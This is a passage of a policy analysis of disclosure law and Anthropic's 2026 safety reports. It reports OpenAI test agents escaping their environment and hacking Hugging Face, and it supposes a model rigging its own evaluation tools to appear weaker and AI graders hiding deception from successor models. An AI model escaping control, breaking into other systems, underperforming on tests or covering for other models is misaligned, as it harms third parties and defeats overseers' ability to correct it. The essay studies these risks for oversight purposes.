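California's maximum penalty of $1 million is far too low to deter the developer in any row. This holds whatever the values of q and d, because even if the error and its discovery were both certain, the developer would lose $1 million for one violation and save at least $20 million. Restoring the original $10 million maximum would not change the choice either, so the legislature's cut mattered less to a decision of this size than one would expect from the argument over it.

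The penalty is a stronger deterrent when checking causes no delay. If staff can read the transcripts while other work continues, at a cost of $250,000, the $1 million maximum is enough to deter skipping the check once q times d exceeds 25%. The product reaches 25% if, for example, the developer thinks its grader has a 50% chance of being wrong and expects investigators to find out half the time. But a developer with such doubts would probably have checked even without the penalty.

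A confident developer is almost impossible to deter this way. If a week's delay costs $196 million, lowering q from 5% to 1% raises the sanction needed from $13 billion to $65 billion. If q is below about 0.45%, the sanction would have to exceed $146.6 billion, which is more than Anthropic's cash, short-term investments and available credit combined. A better record that doubled d to 60% would halve the sanction needed, but even at a q of 5% that leaves $6.5 billion, and no court is likely to impose that much for a misleading sentence in a system card. Only damages for a very large accident could reach that level. Senate Bill 53 leaves other liability intact, so victims could use the record in an ordinary negligence suit.

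The requirement in the last column looks more achievable. In every row, B has to be a little under three times C. An official who could hold back a release for three weeks would therefore make a voluntary one-week delay worthwhile, however much a week was worth to the developer. Unlike a fixed fine, a delay keeps its force as a company's revenue grows, because the cost of the delay grows too.

### The escape in the summer of 2026

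In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI announced the incident itself. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026), citing Politico, reports that California's law did not require OpenAI to disclose it. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold.

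The definitions help explain why. Most kinds of reportable incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. The 2025 amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both this law and the vetoed bill, told Mission Local that choosing the narrower version was a mistake.

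In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or under evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI may have had mixed motives, since Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar escapes within days and a stricter law would bind rivals too.

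Accountability afterwards can do more than assign blame. Publicity about one failure led OpenAI, the company responsible, to propose a rule that would apply before the next one. But the proposal deals with escapes and not with AI graders, because the summer's incident had not exposed a problem with them. A developer could comply with it fully and still release a model after reading 50 of 10,000 transcripts.

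The state's investigation shows why a legal duty can produce a better record than voluntary disclosure. The California Attorney General's office announced a demand for information in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). OpenAI later acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27, according to Xinhua's account of the lawsuit. The office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it tested such models under strict control. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mainly with published material and redacted messages.

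OpenAI disputes the picture these allegations give. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes a spokesman as saying that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge and that OpenAI has been transparent since the incident. Some of the 80 incidents may have been minor. Because no law defined which incidents counted, OpenAI chose which to publish, and outsiders could not tell that the list was incomplete.

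The lawsuit also cites OpenAI's published findings about weaknesses in how it monitors its models. Other developers may conclude that volunteering such findings gives the state material for a case against them. Requiring all developers to disclose them would at least keep a company from looking worse than its competitors because it was more open.

### If the first error is the decisive one

Lawmakers learn most from accidents that are frequent and small. If each of ten releases has a 5% chance of a serious accident, and a legislature fixes the problem completely after the first accident, the expected number of accidents falls only from 0.5 to 0.4, because the fix usually comes too late or not at all. Over 50 releases, the same fix cuts the expected number from 2.5 to 0.9.

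Learning from near misses is far more effective. Suppose there are nine near misses for every accident, so each release also has a 45% chance of a near miss, and the legislature acts after the first event of either kind. Over ten releases, the expected number of accidents falls from 0.5 to 0.1. This is a strong argument for requiring developers to report events that hurt nobody. California's law mostly doesn't require this.

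For AI-produced safety evidence, a near miss might be a case where a grader passed a dangerous transcript and an employee happened to catch it before the release. Developers could report such cases every quarter, along with the number of transcripts people had read. Without that number, a developer whose staff never read any transcripts would report no near misses and appear to have the best grader.

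California's law already provides for some learning from reports. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General must each publish yearly summaries of the reports they have reviewed, and the Department of Technology must recommend updates to some of the law's definitions. The summaries will be anonymous, so readers won't be able to tell whether eight incidents came from one developer or several. Singer, Bateman and colleagues call the law a first step and say that California will need to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) describes a proposal to station independent auditors inside the leading companies. That would go well beyond the audits that legislators dropped in 2025, and the auditors could ask about a grader before the release.

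All of this takes time and depends on people being able to respond after the first failure. California's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warn of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the near future. If they are right, the accident that reveals the flaw in the rules could also make new rules useless.

A wrong AI safety judgment might do lasting damage less visibly. Suppose the older model in the invented case misses a subtle kind of deception, and the developer releases the new model and uses it to grade the next one. If the new model overlooks or hides the same deception, the third model passes too. Each time, the developer would truthfully report that the grader found no serious misconduct. An investigator comparing the reports would find them consistent, and would discover the first error only if somebody had kept the original transcripts and reread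 them.

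## What Anthropic's 2026 reports show

Between February and November 2026, Anthropic published system cards, risk reports and share-sale filings that describe how it uses its own models in safety work and how much those models speed up its research. This is the best-documented series of disclosures by any AI developer so far. Outsiders examined the documents and some responded publicly, so the series can be used to test, roughly, whether disclosure changes what a developer does.

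### Which of the reports the law requires

Anthropic publishes risk reports because of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) calls "the voluntary framework we use to mitigate catastrophic risks". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on the timing and contents of these reports, on redactions and on outside review. When Anthropic announced a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it said it was publishing the report to comply with this policy. So the company was mostly following a rule that it had written and could change. It released version 3.0 of the policy on 24 February, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July.

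California's law requires a report with each new model, and a system card can serve as that report. But the law did not require Anthropic to mention that a Claude model had helped with the testing. The law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also applies to voluntary disclosures, so Anthropic took on some legal risk by disclosing more than it had to.

Unlike the other reports, the share prospectus is required by securities law, and investors can sue over it. Anthropic announced there that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research, but it made its most specific statements about AI-produced safety evidence voluntarily.

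### A model that repaired its own tests

In the February system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that it had used the model to debug the tools that evaluated it. Debugging is less direct than grading, but it can change the result just as much. Suppose a testing tool stops any task after an hour and counts it as a failure, and 12 tasks out of 100 fail only for that reason. A correct repair could raise the model's score from 60 to 72. If the model left the fault in place, it would look less capable than it was, and the developer might decide that weaker safeguards were enough.

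The model need not intend any of this. It could misunderstand the fault, and a tired engineer could accept the repair because the tool now runs. A developer can check such work more easily than a grader's verdicts, since software teams normally record every change to their code. Staff could read the changes, or run the old and new versions of the tool on an earlier model whose abilities they already know. Charnock and colleagues' question about what share of changes a human expert reviews would apply here with almost no rewording.

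Outsiders learned from the disclosure what to examine, but no public evidence links it to a change in how Anthropic tests its models. Anthropic also published the system card at release, so readers worried about the repairs could not have objected beforehand.

### 133 million unfiltered exchanges

The August risk report contains a much larger example. Anthropic runs automatic filters, called classifiers, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that these filters did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with the safeguard, until April 2026. Anthropic used its Claude Sonnet 5 model to screen about 133 million exchanges, and staff read a small sample.

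At one minute each, reading all the exchanges would take about 2.2 million hours, or a year's work for 1,100 people. The practical alternative to an AI screen was a much smaller human check, so it would be unfair to call the use of Sonnet 5 premature in itself. Whether it was premature depends on what Anthropic knew about how often the model misses a dangerous exchange.

A small human sample can't settle this. Suppose staff had read 1,000 random exchanges that the model had passed and found nothing wrong. They could conclude with 95% confidence only that the model had missed problems in at most 0.3% of all the exchanges it passed, or about 400,000. To show with the same confidence that it had missed at most 100, they would have to read about 4 million exchanges and find nothing wrong, which would take about 66,000 hours.

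Planting known examples works far better. If staff hid 300 dangerous exchanges among real ones and the model caught every one, they could be fairly confident that it misses fewer than 1% of similar exchanges. If the real conversations contained 200 such exchanges, the model would then have missed about two at most. For a rare danger, a report should give both the share of planted examples the model caught and the number of exchanges people read. An official who saw only the second number might ask staff to read more exchanges, which would hardly help.

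Discovering the gap also led Anthropic to revise the rating in its February report for the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, which it had made while the filters were still off for contractors. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company quietly raised that rating, though to no higher than "low". Readers of the February report could not have found the mistake, because the report rested on the same false belief about the filters.

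Few journalists gave the missing filters much attention. The Next Web notes that most coverage followed the news site Axios and led on Anthropic's decision, in the same 186-page document, to raise its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The Next Web considered the missing filters more serious.

### The 24-minute review

Anthropic also had a Claude model review the August report before publication, and printed the review. The review took 24 minutes, while a person reading at two minutes a page would need about six hours just to read the report. It included a statement of the model's conflict of interest, since an Anthropic product was assessing Anthropic's account of the risks from its products. It also contained criticisms of the report, which Anthropic called fair but did not fully address before publishing.

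The conflict of interest makes praise in such a review almost useless to an outsider, but it discredits criticism much less. A developer that wanted a flattering review could have trained the model to write one, asked it narrower questions or left the review out. Anthropic published an unfavourable one, which gives readers a list of weaknesses to investigate but doesn't show how many the model overlooked.

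Anthropic accepted the AI's judgment here but published the report anyway. That may have been reasonable, since perfecting a report can delay information that people need. But the review took only 24 minutes, so Anthropic could also run one on its first draft, weeks before publication, when there is still time to gather missing evidence. A later report could then list each criticism and what the company did about it.

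The printed exchange will matter most if one of the criticisms turns out to be important. An investigator would have dated proof that Anthropic knew about the problem and had acknowledged it. Anthropic could cite the same pages in court as evidence of its openness.

### What METR found in the February reports

Anthropic's claims about the speed of its own research are another test of its candour. That speed affects how much people can check, though the claims aren't themselves AI safety judgments. If new models arrive twice as fast and the safety staff stays the same size, each model gets half as many hours of human attention.

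In the February risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model would cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its evidence included a survey of how staff used the model. METR concluded in May that the report did not adequately support this claim. The survey had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and it had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before it could do all of it.

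METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. By then its own tests had shown that the model could not do research and development in key areas, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those areas. If METR had relied only on Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed. A reader who looked only at the two conclusions would have missed the more useful finding, that Anthropic had reached a sound conclusion on weak evidence. A developer that relies on a grader too early makes the same kind of mistake, even if the grader happens to be right.

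METR knew more than the public did. Anthropic had shown it a draft of an internal review and five passages that were left out of the public report, and had answered more than two dozen questions. A reader of the public report could have criticised the survey, but could not have compared the report with the omitted passages.

The review seems to have had some effect. METR produced an updated version and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along similar lines. METR also recommended that Anthropic publish evidence that would give earlier warning of faster progress. Anthropic discussed such leading indicators in August, though it may have already planned to.

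Similarly, METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version of the separate sabotage report, then received a revised version on 3 March and expected the public version to follow the revision. Outside review probably prompted the revision, which took only 20 days. But Anthropic had said the original would appear shortly after Opus 4.6 launched, so even the first version came too late for readers to influence the release.

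### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's policy contains an early warning threshold for research that AI has dramatically accelerated. Zinner (2026) explains the definition in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article that lists a bot as co-author. The pace of progress has doubled if one year brings as much progress as two years would have without much help from AI. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects such a doubling, or if it has a model that could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost.

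Anthropic wrote in its public August report that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version added a central estimate of just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private report.

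The public wording, "less than two", would have been accurate whether the true figure was 1.97 or 1.2, so readers could not tell whether Anthropic was close to its threshold or far from it. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Giving the company's estimate and its range would have been better still, and would have taken no more space.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold by then. Zinner adds that most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking that they had not. Anthropic may well have been right to report that its models were below the threshold, but it failed to report how close they were.

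### What the redactions removed

METR published a broader study on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic provided internal data and interviews from 12 August to 29 October. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

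The public evidence leaves room for doubt. METR's main calculation used a score that combines many benchmarks and gave a factor of 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Brinsa, different assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR was more confident than these figures alone justify because it had seen other evidence. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

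Anthropic said that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could help a less careful company do the same. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders who can't see the missing passages can't tell how much each motive mattered. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

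METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material. It also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore knew that the published figures were only part of the case. By contrast, the August phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" gave no hint that another version contained a sentence expressing more concern.

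More access seems to have led to more redaction. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's October review, drew only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but removed nothing. In the November assessment, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, but it redacted heavily. The October review had much less confidential material to remove, so a count of redactions would be a poor measure of a developer's openness.

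Anthropic's critics had no way to get the missing evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of the study, and endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.) Giving a regulator a confidential copy of the evidence would be less dramatic, though the public would then have to trust the regulator as well as METR.

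### Three versions of the prospectus

Anthropic's account of the threshold then changed twice in two weeks. Zinner compared the relevant paragraph in each version of the filing.

| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had failed to identify one in time before, and "may imminently meet" the threshold, though it had not designated any current model as exceeding it |
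| 10 November | It had met the threshold |

In the final version, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic explained that the decision reflected its expectations of future models and its "overall rate of progress", not the observed performance of its current ones. One day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card concerns a single model, while the filing concerns the company's whole research programme.

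On 5 November, METR reported that the threshold might already have been crossed in July. The next day, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that Anthropic was already past it. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study and was giving her own opinion. Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November. METR's criticism may have forced the change, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

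The public dates don't show whether METR had a strong influence or none. Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet the threshold, and METR published nothing about this until three days later. But METR had been asking questions inside the company since August, and Anthropic must have seen the findings early enough to redact them, so METR could have influenced even the 2 November version.

Anthropic had other reasons to revise the text. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) shows that the 2 November amendment added the company's third-quarter accounts, so its lawyers were already revising the document. They also had a strong reason to include bad news early, because liability for a misleading prospectus is strict. The evidence was also changing. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in a system card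 about six weeks before his November article, and it kept finishing more capable models.

Anthropic's stated reason suggests that METR's published evidence, which concerned past progress, did not persuade the company. But METR had also seen forecasts for a future model, which it could not publish. Public reports can't establish what did persuade Anthropic. An investigator would need the minutes of the meeting where the decision was made, a forecast dated before METR arrived and the successive drafts of the paragraph.

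### What the threshold changed

Anthropic told investors that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The filing also does not identify the future models behind the decision or the acceleration expected from them.

Announcing that a threshold has been met now obliges Anthropic to do less than it would have under the company's earlier policy. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old version specified the safeguards required at each level of capability, and that Anthropic had committed to pause. The current policy separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. This position is understandable for a company with competitors.

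One of the plans would create more AI-produced safety evidence. Anthropic aims to have "eyes on everything", which means recording critical development work and using AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. As research speeds up, people will be able to read a smaller share of those records. Anthropic would then rely most on AI judgments just when it had declared that its research was becoming harder to follow. It also plans systematic tests of its models' alignment, which could provide some independent evidence if people design and check the tests.

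In one sign of restraint, Anthropic wrote in the 2 November amendment that it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight and was considering a policy change to preserve human control, according to Yang Liang (2026) of the Chinese news site DoNews. If the company adopts such a policy, its next reports could show how much human oversight it considers meaningful.

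### Sorting the episodes

The table classifies each disclosure by its visible result. A "later correction" means Anthropic afterwards changed a report, a rating or its evidence, whether or not an outsider caused the change.

| Disclosure | Who responded | What changed | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 debugged its own evaluation tools | Nobody with a known influence | Nothing visible | No visible effect |
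| Sabotage report, February | METR | Anthropic revised the document by 3 March | Later correction |
| Evidence on automated research, February | METR | Anthropic discussed leading indicators in August | Later correction, possibly planned anyway |
| Missing filters and the Sonnet 5 screen | Journalists and bloggers | Anthropic raised February's rating | Later correction, made by Anthropic itself |
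| Claude's review of the August report | Anthropic, which called the criticisms fair | It published without fully addressing them | No visible effect |
| Speed-up "not yet by a factor of 2" | METR and commentators | Anthropic declared the threshold met in November | Later correction, cause unknown |

None of the six includes public evidence that expecting to report a decision led Anthropic to delay a release, add human checks or drop an AI judgment. This counts against the more ambitious hopes for disclosure, but less than it may seem to, because the effect that experiments on accountability would predict is also the one that leaves the fewest traces in published documents. For example, if an engineer had a colleague check Claude's repairs because the system card would mention them, outsiders would see only a better test.

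The reports also aren't a fair test of the strongest form of disclosure, because no official with the power to delay a release received a short form two weeks before it. Anthropic's readers got long documents, often after the decision, and could respond only by publishing something themselves. Under those conditions, anyone could expect little more than corrections to the next report.

In a follow-up letter about separate security incidents at Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar complained that the company had not fully answered earlier questions. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. The office asked which models, tests and dates those runs covered, and whether the company could now confirm that there were no other incidents. The number of runs is hard to interpret without that information, just as the 133 million screened exchanges are hard to interpret without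 a catch rate.

### What less willing developers might disclose

Anthropic is a poor guide to how other developers would respond to a legal duty to disclose. It chose to publish most of this information, invited METR in and published criticism of its own report. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he would have expected mistakes at least as bad as those in the August report, but would not have expected the company to reveal them all. He made this conditional on the company not silently leaving out the worst. A mandate would reveal little new about a developer that already discloses so much, but a great deal about a more secretive one.

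A disclosure duty could be worthwhile even if it made the most open company more cautious. As an invented example, suppose five developers could each answer ten useful questions about AI-produced safety evidence. Without a law, one open developer answers eight and the other four answer two each, for a total of 16 answers out of a possible 50. If a law led all five to answer six, the public or the regulator would have 30 answers, although the open developer would answer fewer than before. The gain would disappear if the new answers were boilerplate.

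Some of Anthropic's disclosures would be a good basis for fixed questions. A regulator could ask whether the model under test had changed any of the testing tools, and what share of those changes a person had reviewed. It could also ask for an estimate and a range whenever a developer reports being below a threshold. "Not yet by a factor of 2" would then be an incomplete answer, and a secretive developer would have to give the number or visibly refuse.

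The missing filters would be much harder to uncover. Anthropic had to notice the gap, search a huge number of old exchanges and reopen a rating that nobody outside had questioned. A less willing developer could choose not to look, just as it could leave a grader untested. The law would therefore have to require the search itself, for example through a yearly test of whether each safeguard that a developer relies on in its reports is running. An auditor could do much of that test by sending harmless trial requests that the filter should block, including through contractors' accounts.

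An AI review is the easiest disclosure to manipulate. A developer could run the review five times and publish the mildest result, or tell the model to comment only on clarity. This would be harder if the regulator chose the instructions and required the developer to report every run. But the developer might also stop asking its models for frank criticism of drafts that nobody requires it to review, and so lose an easy way to find mistakes. To avoid this, a sensible rule would apply only when the developer cites an AI review as evidence that a model is safe.
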